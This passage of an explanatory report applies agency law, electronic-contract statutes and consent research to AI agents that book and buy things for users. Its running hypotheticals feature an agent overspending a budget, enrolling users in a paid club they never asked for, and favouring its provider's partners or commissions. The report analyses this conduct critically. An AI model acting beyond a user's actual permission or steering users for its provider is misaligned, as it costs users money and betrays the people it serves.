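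That authority has limits. Open Casebook adapts an example from the Restatement in which Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul in junior high school, slips in a clause sending any claims about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to sign a contract for the books, but not one with that clause. The casebook compares *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it.

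By the same reasoning, an agent that books a flight could accept the airline's ordinary rules on baggage and check-in, but not a clause about an unrelated dispute. The non-refundable fare is a harder case because, although fare rules are part of buying a ticket, the agent has a choice of fares, and the request alone doesn't give it a reasonable belief about which one the user wants.

### Liability without authority

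An airline usually can't know what a customer told a travel agent in private. The law protects third parties like the airline through *apparent authority*. If the conduct of the principal (the customer, in this case) leads a third party to reasonably believe that someone has authority, the deal binds the principal even if the belief is wrong. As DeMott notes, private limits on authority don't affect third parties who are unaware of them. Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of international commercial law, has a similar rule.

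If the agent pays $650 for the flight despite the $600 limit, the airline can probably keep the money because it saw an ordinary booking and a valid card. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty to act only within actual authority, set out in section 8.09 of the Restatement, and might owe the client the extra $50.

The booking service is in a weaker position than the airline. It received the user's instruction directly and knows how it obtained agreement to its clause about offers, so it would struggle to show a reasonable belief that the user wanted the travel club. To collect the $15 a month, it has to rely on the contract alone, which establishes at most that the user must pay.

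### Loyalty, and powers that need an express grant

Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the agent's work, or use the principal's confidential information for the agent's own or someone else's purposes. A travel agent who took a secret commission on club memberships, or sold a client's travel history to a hotel chain, would breach these duties unless the client consented.

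Section 8.06 requires much more for that consent than acceptance of boilerplate. The human agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clause about "offers" that leaves out both the price and the commission would not meet the disclosure requirement.

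DeMott contrasts this with the consent behind ordinary transactions. A principal can authorize a human agent in general terms at the outset, and that consent continues to cover later deals, including some the principal would by then prefer to avoid. For disloyal acts, she compares the standard to the one for consent to an intentional tort, such as a punch, where the law requires that the person actually be willing for it to happen.

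A principal can relax the disclosure rule by telling a human agent that they don't wish to know certain facts. A client who says "I don't care what you earn on this, just book it" has given up the right to hear about the commission. The same sentence counts for much less if the provider's lawyers wrote it and the client never saw it.

#### Powers of attorney

A general power of attorney lets someone manage another person's property and affairs. It is one of the broadest grants of authority an individual can make, yet many US states limit what its general wording covers. The Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) and the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) both require an express grant in the document before a human agent can make a gift, change a beneficiary designation, or pass their authority to someone else.

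The Texas Estates Code is stricter when the human agent stands to gain. Unless the document says otherwise, an agent who isn't the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant can't use these powers to acquire an interest in the principal's property, even if the document expressly authorizes the agent to make gifts.

Most of the listed acts can give away the principal's property or change who inherits it, and the principal may not discover a mistake in time to correct it. A designer could draw up a similar list for an AI agent, which might include starting a recurring charge, sending personal data to a company not involved in the booking, and handing the task to another firm's agent. General wording such as "manage my travel" would then never cover these acts.

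However, requiring an express grant achieves little if the provider can add one to its terms, such as "We may enrol you in paid travel clubs." The standard form for a power of attorney addresses this by having principals initial each special power separately, beside a warning that it could significantly reduce their property. Principals also know that they are appointing someone to act for them, which people rarely think about when they open an account on a travel site.

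### Software is not a legal agent

These duties don't apply directly to software. A legal agent must be a person or an organization, and the official comments to the Restatement treat a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for its own mistakes, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website.

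The company that runs an AI agent can be a legal agent, with the software as its tool, depending on the facts. DeMott discusses *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, in which customers bid for hotel rooms and Priceline, when it could get a room for less than the bid, kept the difference without telling them. The customers argued that this breached a travel agent's duty to its clients. The Second Circuit rejected the claim in 2013 because they hadn't plausibly shown that Priceline was their agent. A service that takes detailed instructions and acts on them throughout a booking looks more like a legal agent, since the principal's right of control is part of the definition. But the company will probably deny the relationship in its terms, and courts have had few chances to decide the question for AI services.

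Even where agency law doesn't apply, developers can use it as a model. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, accepts that an AI system cannot currently owe fiduciary duties. He proposes teaching systems to predict how the law would judge a human agent in the same position, and rewarding them for staying within their authority and acting loyally. In his view, law has mostly been used to penalize bad conduct by AI, but it could also be used to teach AI systems how to act.

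Boeglin divides the problem of aligning AI with human aims into four parts:

- **control**: keeping the system to its task;
- **orientation**: settling whom it serves;
- **divination**: working out what that person wants;
- **ethics**: respecting limits that hold even if the user wouldn't mind crossing them.

His example is a request to ChatGPT for a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on May 30, 2027. The top-rated hotel with a vacancy costs $1,000 because the Indianapolis 500 is on that day. The request literally covers that room, but whether the user would want it depends on whether they are coming for the race. An equally good hotel in nearby Indianapolis would be much cheaper. If one hotel pays OpenAI a higher commission, loyalty requires the system to ignore that.

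Agency law is attractive as a model because courts have applied it to many ordinary errands, and lawyers have recorded the results. It also avoids arguments about whether software has beliefs, because a designer can ask what a reasonable human assistant would have believed given the same instructions and knowledge of the user. The model is weaker on incentives. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay damages or lose a client. Software doesn't face those penalties, so the pressure to stay within its authority has to come from its training and from holding the provider responsible.

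### Whose act is it when software clicks?

Statutes on electronic contracts address a narrower matter, *attribution*, the legal rule that treats an act of software as the act of the person using it. They mostly responded to a worry that contracts made by machines might not count as contracts. As a result, they do much to bind users but have little to do with what users permitted.

#### US statutes

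The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law that every US state except New York has adopted. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that UETA's definition of an "electronic agent" is broad enough to include AI agents. Under section 14 of UETA, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms.

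According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the "programming and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that this assumes the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing. But a developer could program an agent to favour a partner's shop, and a purchase there would reflect the developer's intention at least as much as the user's.

Section 10 deals with errors. Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. An individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the result if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. To do so, they must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

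According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, users could therefore escape purchases by AI agents that gave them no such chance, and companies can't remove this right through their terms. That reading may be too generous, because the section's wording best fits a person who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated site, whereas the dog-food buyer gave a sensible instruction and their own software made the mistake. A court might have to apply the ordinary law of mistake, which section 10 preserves. The section fits the travel club case even less well, because the agent enrolled the user deliberately.

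The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognizes contracts made by electronic agents if their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It doesn't define when an action is attributable, and it has no special rule for unexpected purchases by an agent. New York has its own electronic-signature law, and Proskauer thinks a court there might apply E-SIGN or borrow from UETA.

#### International model rules

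The newer Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on trade law published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), explicitly covers unpredictable systems. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure. The user can't avoid attribution just because the outcome was unexpected. But the guide separates attribution from liability, which it leaves to other law.

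Under Article 8, an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. One explanation given during the drafting was that an action is unexpected if the party, knowing of it from the outset, would have made no contract or a fundamentally different one. This is close to asking whether the user would reject the action, but Article 8 also depends on what the other party knew or should have known.

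An airline that sells a $650 ticket can't know about a $600 limit, so Article 8 wouldn't help the user. A pet shop that receives an order for 101 two-packs from a household might have to ask whether it was a mistake. However, the parties can agree to exclude Article 8, so the shop's boilerplate could remove the protection. The Model Law also doesn't cover the relationship between a user and the company that supplies the system, where most questions of permission arise.

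The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that proposes legal reforms, pays more attention to that relationship. Its members adopted rules on AI assistants for consumers on April 15, 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* covers the design and supply of assistants, the contracts they make, and suppliers' liability to third parties. Under this approach, an unexpected purchase raises questions about how the supplier built the assistant as well as whether the sale binds the consumer. The rules are a proposal, so a consumer can't rely on them in court unless a legislature adopts them.

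Scholars disagree about why users should answer for software they don't supervise, and Gilbert + Tobin compares two theories. Lauren Scholz would treat algorithms as "constructive agents", applying parts of agency law without making them legal persons. She doubts that vague instructions show enough intention to support a contract. Oliver's theory treats anyone who deploys an agent as openly offering to contract on whatever terms it proposes. This theory is simpler and gives sellers more certainty, but it explains only why the user takes the risk of a bad deal. Someone who lends a friend a credit card also takes a risk without approving every purchase, so accepting the risk doesn't show that the user authorized the deal.

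### A child's click in *McGinty v. Uber*

*McGinty v. Zheng* (2024), a New Jersey Appellate Division decision usually called *McGinty v. Uber*, is a useful comparison because the person who clicked may have been a child doing a task for someone else. Georgia and John McGinty were passengers in an Uber in March 2022 when its driver ran a red light and hit another car. Both were seriously injured, and they sued. Uber asked for arbitration under updated terms that someone had accepted on Georgia's phone in January 2022 by ticking a box and pressing "Confirm".

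The couple believed that their daughter, a minor, had accepted the terms while using the phone to follow an Uber Eats delivery. The screen required users to confirm that they were at least 18. The trial judge refused to order arbitration because the clause didn't make clear enough that users were giving up their right to go to court, a reason unrelated to the daughter.

The appeals court reversed and enforced the clause that Georgia "or her minor daughter, while using her cell phone" had accepted, so its holding applies whichever of them clicked. Uber (2024) had argued in its brief that the daughter acted as her mother's agent. The Rossmann Group wiki, a consumer-rights site, reports that the court explained both actual and apparent authority when it discussed the daughter's role.

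There is a reasonable case that the couple's daughter had authority to accept the terms. By their own account, she had permission to use the phone and ordered food for the family. The app wouldn't work until someone accepted the new terms, so accepting them was necessary to get dinner. But a clause about car-crash injuries has little to do with dinner, and looks rather like the bullying clause in Adam's book contract.

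The daughter's click may also have mattered less than the publicity suggested, because Georgia didn't dispute that she herself had accepted an earlier version of the terms in April 2021, which also contained an arbitration provision. The opinion is unpublished and isn't binding in other cases. The court left the arbitrator to decide whether John was also subject to arbitration, according to Legal Newsline's *New Jersey Appellate Court upholds arbitration agreement in McGinty v. Uber technologies* (2024).

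A designer shouldn't take *McGinty* as evidence that people who hand over a phone permit whatever is done on it. The mother, a practising lawyer, would presumably have wanted to read the screen if her daughter had asked, "Can I give up your right to sue if their driver injures you?"

### Does the user know what the agent has read?

Under agency law's rule of *imputation* (Restatement section 5.03), courts generally treat a principal as knowing the facts that a human agent knows, if those facts matter to the agent's duties. A buyer whose lawyer read the contract, for example, usually can't plead ignorance of its contents. Since an AI agent can read every page of an airline's terms before booking, a provider might argue that the user should count as having read them too.

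The law has not settled this question for software. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on the user's state of mind, which courts might have inferred from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

The best-known decision is Singapore's *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a technical fault, trading programs on Quoine's cryptocurrency platform made deals with B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, which depended on whether B2C2 knew that the other side was mistaken. As Gilbert + Tobin explains, the programs were deterministic and had no minds of their own, so the court looked at what the programmer knew. The programs had worked exactly as programmed, and B2C2 won.

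That approach doesn't work well for current AI agents. Their behaviour is less predictable, and the people who built them are usually strangers to the user. An engineer at an AI company has probably never seen the airline's terms, so the engineer's knowledge is no evidence of what the user knew.

Some form of imputation has practical appeal because, without it, users could have agents read and accept everything, then deny knowledge of any term that became inconvenient. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, also thinks agents could keep much better records than people do. At a consumer company where he worked, people spent a median of under four seconds on the screen for accepting terms. He proposes that agents evaluate each clause and, before every action, record which clause applies and why the action complies with it. Such a log would be useful in a dispute, but it would show how the software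 interpreted the terms, and the user might never open it.

When an agent goes through the checkout, the user has no realistic chance to review the terms there. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, thinks this gives the user a stronger complaint about unfair procedure than someone who saw a link to the terms and ignored it. Imputing the agent's knowledge to the user would undercut that complaint, which is a reason to be cautious about doing so. In one of the firm's examples, a household agent buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a subscription. It would be odd to treat the buyer as knowing about the subscription just because the software had processed the page.

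Agency law has safeguards against this sort of result. It generally doesn't impute to the principal what a human agent learns while acting against the principal's interests, and this exception might cover an AI agent that steers users towards a provider's paid club. Human agents must also pass on information they know the principal would want, so a travel agent who notices that a fare is non-refundable is supposed to tell the client. An AI agent that has read the same fare rules has, if anything, more reason to mention them, because it can't assume the user will read them.

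### *Amazon v. Perplexity*: when a platform objects

An agent may need permission from the platform as well as the user. This issue arose in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon objected that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

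On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge thought it didn't matter that customers had given the assistant access, because Amazon had not. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a test that requires authorization from both the user and the platform.

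The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity never communicates directly with Amazon's servers. The judges therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with help from software that is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

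The decision is deliberately limited to a preliminary order and two anti-hacking statutes, and it leaves open claims based on contract or tort. Cooley notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact a website directly.

Neither court had to decide whether a customer had authorized a particular purchase. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but only to show that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm, and the appeals court found this argument weak. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief opposing Amazon's interpretation of the statutes, called the ruling "a win for user control". Pattison and colleagues similarly argue that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. A provider can cite both in a dispute with a platform, but neither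 helps it show that a customer wanted the travel club.

Treating the user as the one who accesses Amazon may also create a problem for them. In a footnote, the court preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now pursue users. If so, a customer who has never read Amazon's ban on agents could break it by asking an agent to buy something. The agent may be the only one that has read the ban, so it should warn the customer before it logs in.

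## What people know and expect when they click

An agent that reads a shop's terms before logging in does something hardly any customers do. Judges and contract theorists have long assumed that people skip boilerplate, and researchers have since measured how much they skip. A designer also needs to know what people think the terms contain and what they think they have permitted by accepting them.

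### How few people read

The most realistic evidence comes from ordinary shopping. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

A 2009 working paper of the same name, also by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, gives more detail for a smaller sample of 66 companies. The shoppers belonged to a panel of US households that let a research company record every web page they opened. The study left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at checkout, so opening the licence was always optional. Even a one-second look counted. Shoppers opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. The median look lasted 29 seconds, although a typical licence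 would take eight to ten minutes to read.

These figures weaken one economic defence of boilerplate, that a few careful readers protect everyone else. If a firm can't tell readers from non-readers, it has to offer both groups the same terms, and bad terms would drive the readers away. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, who developed this argument in 1979, gave an example in which about a third of buyers had to be informed for it to work. Bakos and colleagues found that far fewer than 1% read the terms, though they point out that a firm might still offer decent terms to protect its reputation.

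Putting the terms somewhere more obvious doesn't seem to help much. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that a more prominent licence had little effect on how many software shoppers read it. The few who did read it were just as likely to buy when the licence was one-sided. They may not have understood it, or they may have disliked it and wanted the software anyway.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 people to sign up for an invented social network called NameDrop. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to the consumer law scholar Jeff Sovern. About 74% chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that should have taken about half an hour to read.

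All participants then saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms let the company share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give the company their first-born child. About 98% of participants missed these clauses.

Older people did not do much better. In a later experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over, 83% agreed to terms that obliged them to give up a kidney or an eyeball, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*. The privacy policy had a more believable clause, described in York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022), that let the company turn on the camera and microphone of the user's device, and 91.4% accepted it.

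The absurd clauses are good evidence about whether people read the terms, but they also show how little we can learn from a click about what someone wants. The students who accepted NameDrop's terms presumably felt the same about giving away a child as those who declined. An agent acting on that clause could have cited a recorded "I agree" from nearly everyone in the study.

### How long reading would take

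Skipping the terms is usually sensible. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimates that an average American would need 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, with a range of 181 to 304 hours a year. The paper reaches this figure by multiplying the time needed to read one policy by the number of different sites the average user visited in a year. The median policy on 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about 10 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the paper estimates from audience data that the average user visited 1,462 sites. Its conclusion gives 201 hours instead, but only 244 fits its estimate of what that time would be worth.

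The number of sites is the weakest part of this estimate, because McDonald and Cranor had to scale it up from weekly and monthly figures. They also assumed only one reading of each policy a year and left out terms of service, both of which lower the estimate. Skimming would save some time, but perhaps less than people hope. When they gave 212 people a policy and first asked them to find the company's street address, the typical time was about six minutes.

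Policies have since become longer and harder to read, according to research cited in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026). Their own study compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 for coverage and clarity, but not length. It found that many of the rules were vague and differed widely between companies. The researchers had difficulty working out which of Google's terms applied to Gemini, a step an ordinary user would have to take before reading the rules.

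Reading the terms carefully can also give a user the wrong idea of a product. Davidson and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health for people with health questions. The statement and the product may be legally compatible, since answering questions isn't necessarily diagnosis, but a user could reasonably wonder what to rely on.

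Some of the terms people accept unread would surprise them. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, which summarizes the survey by Newman and Sawicki, reports that about 85% of the contracts license the provider to use material that customers submit. Many also let the provider pass that licence on to other companies. Someone who uploads a photograph to have strangers removed from the background probably has a narrower use in mind.

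Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested a seemingly obvious remedy, clearer writing. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes their experiment, a fake survey that asked about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop medical treatments. Participants saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. Some followed all the usual advice, such as clear headings, concrete examples and a readable font, and others followed little or none of it. A control group saw a blank screen.

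Good design did not change what people understood about their rights or how much they disclosed. The clearest version told them that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurers. Chilton reported that people were "very pleased" with the policy, and the control group, which saw a blank screen, was also satisfied. Participants may not have taken in the warning, or they may not have minded. They may also have trusted what looked like medical research more than they would trust a travel site.

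### What people assume the terms say

Someone who hasn't read a document can still guess correctly what is in it. Most travellers know that an airline limits baggage without reading its terms. So the gap between what people expect and what the terms contain is more useful to a designer than the number of people who read them.

In *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2013) asked Facebook users what they thought the site's terms said. Users were right about many of the provisions, but a few were worse than they expected. Ayres and Schwartz call this mistake "term optimism".

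One proposal is for firms to survey their customers about what they think the terms say, then warn them prominently about the unpleasant surprises. A surprising term without that warning would be presumed unenforceable. This makes better use of people's limited attention than asking them to read everything. A booking service could survey its customers to find out whether they know that the terms let an AI agent enrol them in a paid club.

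But customers who have learned to expect the club may still not want it, so a survey about AI agents also has to ask whether respondents would accept the agent's action.

### Fees that people dislike and still feel bound by

It would be convenient if people simply thought that terms they hadn't read didn't count. They mostly think the opposite.

Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) asked 100 people, recruited through a website that pays for short online tasks, about a man called Kevin who activates a new credit card without reading the contract. He then finds that the card charges $5 for paying his bill online, which he had planned to do. Some participants read that the contract was two pages long, and others that it was 15. In the two-page group, 76% thought it reasonable to expect Kevin to read the contract, compared with 34% in the 15-page group.

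The length of the contract made almost no difference to judgments of consent. When the contract was short, 86% said that Kevin had consented to the fee, compared with 82% when it was long. Yet 82% of the short-contract group and 88% of the long-contract group wanted to ban hidden fees like this one. Many people must therefore have believed both that Kevin had agreed to the fee and that the company shouldn't have been able to charge it this way.

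Perhaps they thought that anyone who signs without reading accepts the risk of a bad term. That would be a coherent view, but a second experiment by Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that it may not be the whole explanation. In that experiment, 149 people read two stories about customers who hadn't read their terms. In one, Jill buys a car with a warranty that doesn't cover vandalism. Half the participants also learned that somebody had later scratched her car with a key.

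Those who knew about the scratch agreed more strongly that Jill had consented to the exclusion, averaging 5.55 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.66 among those who didn't know. The other story, about an insurance policy and ruined baseball cards, produced a smaller difference of borderline statistical significance. Jill did the same thing when she bought the car in both versions, so the later damage shouldn't affect whether she consented. Wilkinson-Ryan's explanation is that people like to think of the market as fair, so they look for a way to blame the customer when something goes wrong.

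#### When the seller has lied

Fine print seems to have this effect even when it contradicts what a seller said. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) uses a story based on a real US enforcement case. A car salesman tells William that a payment plan has no fees and shows him a flyer for "No Fee Financing". William signs without reading the contract, which charges $2.99 for every payment. The story states that he wouldn't have enrolled if he had known about the charge.

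The researchers asked 57 members of the public and 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools about William. The percentages below are the share of respondents who agreed somewhat or strongly with each statement.

| Statement | Public | Legally trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| A court would probably make William pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fee | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make William pay | 32% | 21% |

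The groups are small and differ in more than legal training, so the exact gap between them deserves little weight. The most useful comparison is within the public's column, where about twice as many people thought William had consented as thought it fair to make him pay. 62% thought he had consented to the fee, even though they had just read that he would have refused it.

In another experiment, 151 people read about a car loan, a mortgage and a phone plan. The phone plan was called "Unlimited World", but its contract capped calls at 1,000 minutes a month. When a fee was in the contract, people's judgments of consent and fairness didn't differ significantly between a seller who had lied about it and one who had just failed to mention it. People were much less willing to hold the customer to the fee when the seller lied and the contract didn't contain it.

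In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers found a similar pattern beyond consumer contracts. Most people thought that someone could consent despite being deceived, including in cases about surgery and police searches. Philosophers and lawyers generally think that a serious lie undermines consent, so they may use the word more strictly than most people do.

#### Vague policies and explicit ones

In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) tested whether more explicit wording gives a provider clearer permission, using excerpts from the privacy policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. Some participants read vague versions, including language that courts had found insufficient to notify customers, while others read explicit ones. The part of the research on Facebook's facial recognition and the automated scanning of Gmail had 1,441 participants, according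 to the University of Chicago Law School.

The wording made no measurable difference, although many participants had read the excerpts closely. Participants generally thought they had authorized the practices with either wording, and they also found them intrusive. Strahilevitz suggests that the public relies more on experience than on the text, and assumes that large companies are entitled to do what they are known to do.

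Providers can cite this result as evidence that users regard even a vague document as permission. Critics can reply that permission that doesn't depend on a document's wording doesn't really come from the document. The critics seem to have the better argument, because a court had already found some of the vague language inadequate, yet participants still thought it had authorized the practice.

### Why "bound" and "permitted" need separate questions

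Suppose a booking service surveys its customers to find out whether its agent may enrol them in the travel club. It shows them the terms and asks, "Did you consent to this?" If they answer as people did about Kevin and William, a large majority may say yes. The service could then report that most users had permitted the enrolment, even though most would have refused it.

The word "consent" invites several different answers. A customer might mean that they clicked the button, that a court would make them pay, that they have only themselves to blame, or that they were happy to join. Only the last of these tells the agent that enrolling them was what they wanted. A better survey would separate them:

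1. If the agent had told you beforehand that the club costs $15 a month, would you have said yes?
2. Did you think the agent was allowed to enrol you without asking?
3. Do you think you have to pay for the months already charged?

Someone can answer no, no and yes without contradiction. The first question tests for an action the user would reject. It should come before any mention of a signed document or an unexpected bill, since Jill's case suggests that news of a loss can change how people judge consent. The same care applies when people reviewing an agent's past decisions already know how each one turned out.

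Asking whether a term is fair is also useful, but it is a poor substitute for asking whether the user wants it. A traveller may think a non-refundable fare is fair and still not want one for a trip whose dates might change.

The distinction also affects what a provider should infer when customers don't complain. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked 100 people what they would do if they were a customer who had been deceived about a fee on a car loan. When the contract included the fee, 73% said they would just put up with it, 10% mentioned legal action, and few planned to complain to the company or leave a bad review. When the contract didn't mention the fee, only 15% said they would put up with it, and 57% mentioned legal action.

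A service with a clause about paid offers should therefore expect few complaints even if most customers dislike what its agent does. Telling people about their rights may help somewhat. In another experiment, learning about consumer protection law changed how people judged these contracts but didn't fully overcome the feeling that the written terms were final.

### Estimating what a user would reject

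*Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, an article in a Harvard law and technology journal, predicts that cheap consumer agents may come to reject objectionable privacy terms automatically, without trying to negotiate them. To do that, an agent needs some estimate of what its own user finds objectionable.

The user's own statements are the easiest evidence to use. A user who has said "no subscriptions" has ruled out the travel club, and that is better evidence than any survey of other customers. But few people will think of everything in advance, and broad statements are hard to apply. A user who says "I care about privacy" may or may not mind a hotel knowing their arrival time.

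People also tend to overstate how much they read. Wilkinson-Ryan asked 120 people how much of a three-page credit card contract they would read, either carefully or well enough to get the gist. They estimated 65% for themselves and 33% for the average consumer. Both figures look far too high compared with how much the software shoppers read, although people may pay more attention to a credit card contract than to a software licence. In a survey quoted in Woodstock Institute's *License to deceive*, an average of 67% of consumers admitted to not reading all the terms of contracts such as software licences, leases and home loans. If an agent asks a user "Do you usually check the fare rules?", the answer will probably overstate how often they do.

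Past choices avoid that problem, and they work well when the user could see the alternatives. If someone has paid extra for a refundable fare on eight of their last ten trips, the agent has a good reason to ask before buying a nonrefundable one. It should still check that the old trips resemble the new one, because an employer may have paid for the refundable tickets.

Choices about hidden or uncertain consequences are much weaker evidence. Researchers have long puzzled over people who say they value privacy and then give their data away. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online field experiment that tested whether this comes from temptation or from uncertainty about the risks. The results pointed to uncertainty, which suggests that people were making reasonable choices with incomplete information. So an agent can't infer much from a user's acceptance of 20 data-sharing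 notices if the user didn't know where the data would go. It also can't infer much from six months of payments for a travel club, because the user may never have noticed the charge.

A third source of evidence is how people react when someone describes the action plainly. This evidence most closely matches the definition of an action the user would reject, and a provider can collect it from a sample of customers before releasing an agent. Even with a plain description, a survey has limits, because saying yes has no consequences and, as Ben-Shahar and Chilton found, people may seem content with almost anything.

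An agent can avoid most of these difficulties by describing the action to the actual user just before taking it, since the choice is then real and the details are known. But these requests take up the user's time, and people who receive too many start approving them without thinking.

Evidence from other customers is least useful for the non-refundable fare, because travellers differ in how likely they are to cancel. Suppose the refundable ticket costs $540 and the non-refundable one costs $500. On cost alone, the non-refundable ticket is the better choice if the chance of cancelling is below about 7%, because a traveller who cancels gets back the $540 but loses the $500. Someone flying to a wedding next week may be well below that figure, and someone waiting for a visa may be far above it. The agent can't work out which kind of traveller it is booking for from a survey showing that most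 customers prefer the cheaper fare, but a calendar entry containing "if visa arrives" would be a good reason to ask.

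## How the click compares with informed consent

An agent that asks a traveller "What if your visa doesn't arrive?" before buying a non-refundable ticket does roughly what a surgeon should do before an operation. Medicine aims for *informed consent*, which is permission that someone gives voluntarily, understanding what they are permitting. Hospitals and researchers have often treated a signed form as informed consent, which led to mistakes similar to the one an agent would make by relying on terms of service.

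### The elements of informed consent

In *Informed Consent*, the bioethicists Beauchamp and Faden (1995) divide informed consent into seven elements. The last column of the table applies these elements to a user who clicked "I agree" on the booking service's terms and now finds that the agent has signed them up for the travel club.

| Element | What it requires | The click |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The person is able to understand and decide | Usually present |
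| Voluntariness | Nobody else controls the decision | Doubtful, as the user can't refuse this clause and keep the account |
| Disclosure | The other party explains the facts that matter | A clause about "offers", with no price |
| Recommendation | The other party proposes a plan | None |
| Understanding | The person grasps the facts and the plan | Very rare |
| Decision | The person decides in favour of the plan | A decision to open an account |
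| Authorization | The person gives permission to carry it out | Only on paper |

For Beauchamp and Faden, disclosure covers only the risks and benefits that a reasonable patient would need to know to choose between the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* also describes a more personal standard, based on what this particular patient would want to know, given their own values. The personal standard may be easier for an agent to meet than for a busy doctor. Most users would want to know the club's price, but a user who hates subscriptions would also want to know that it is a subscription.

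*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) also separates two meanings of informed consent. In the first, *autonomous authorization*, a person who substantially understands an action, and is substantially free from other people's control, intentionally authorizes someone to do it. Just going along with a proposal isn't enough. The second, *effective consent*, is approval that satisfies an institution's rules, whatever they are.

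A person can give either kind of consent without the other. A thoughtful 15-year-old may understand an operation and want it, but be too young to give effective consent. A confused adult may sign every page correctly without authorizing anything in the first sense.

A log entry showing that a user accepted the terms in January is evidence of effective consent. Providers need such records, and Beauchamp and Faden accept that institutions must also consider efficiency and what they can fairly ask of their staff. But they would judge an institution's rules mainly by how well those rules help people make autonomous decisions. A rule that lets an agent enrol people in a club they have never heard of does badly by that standard.

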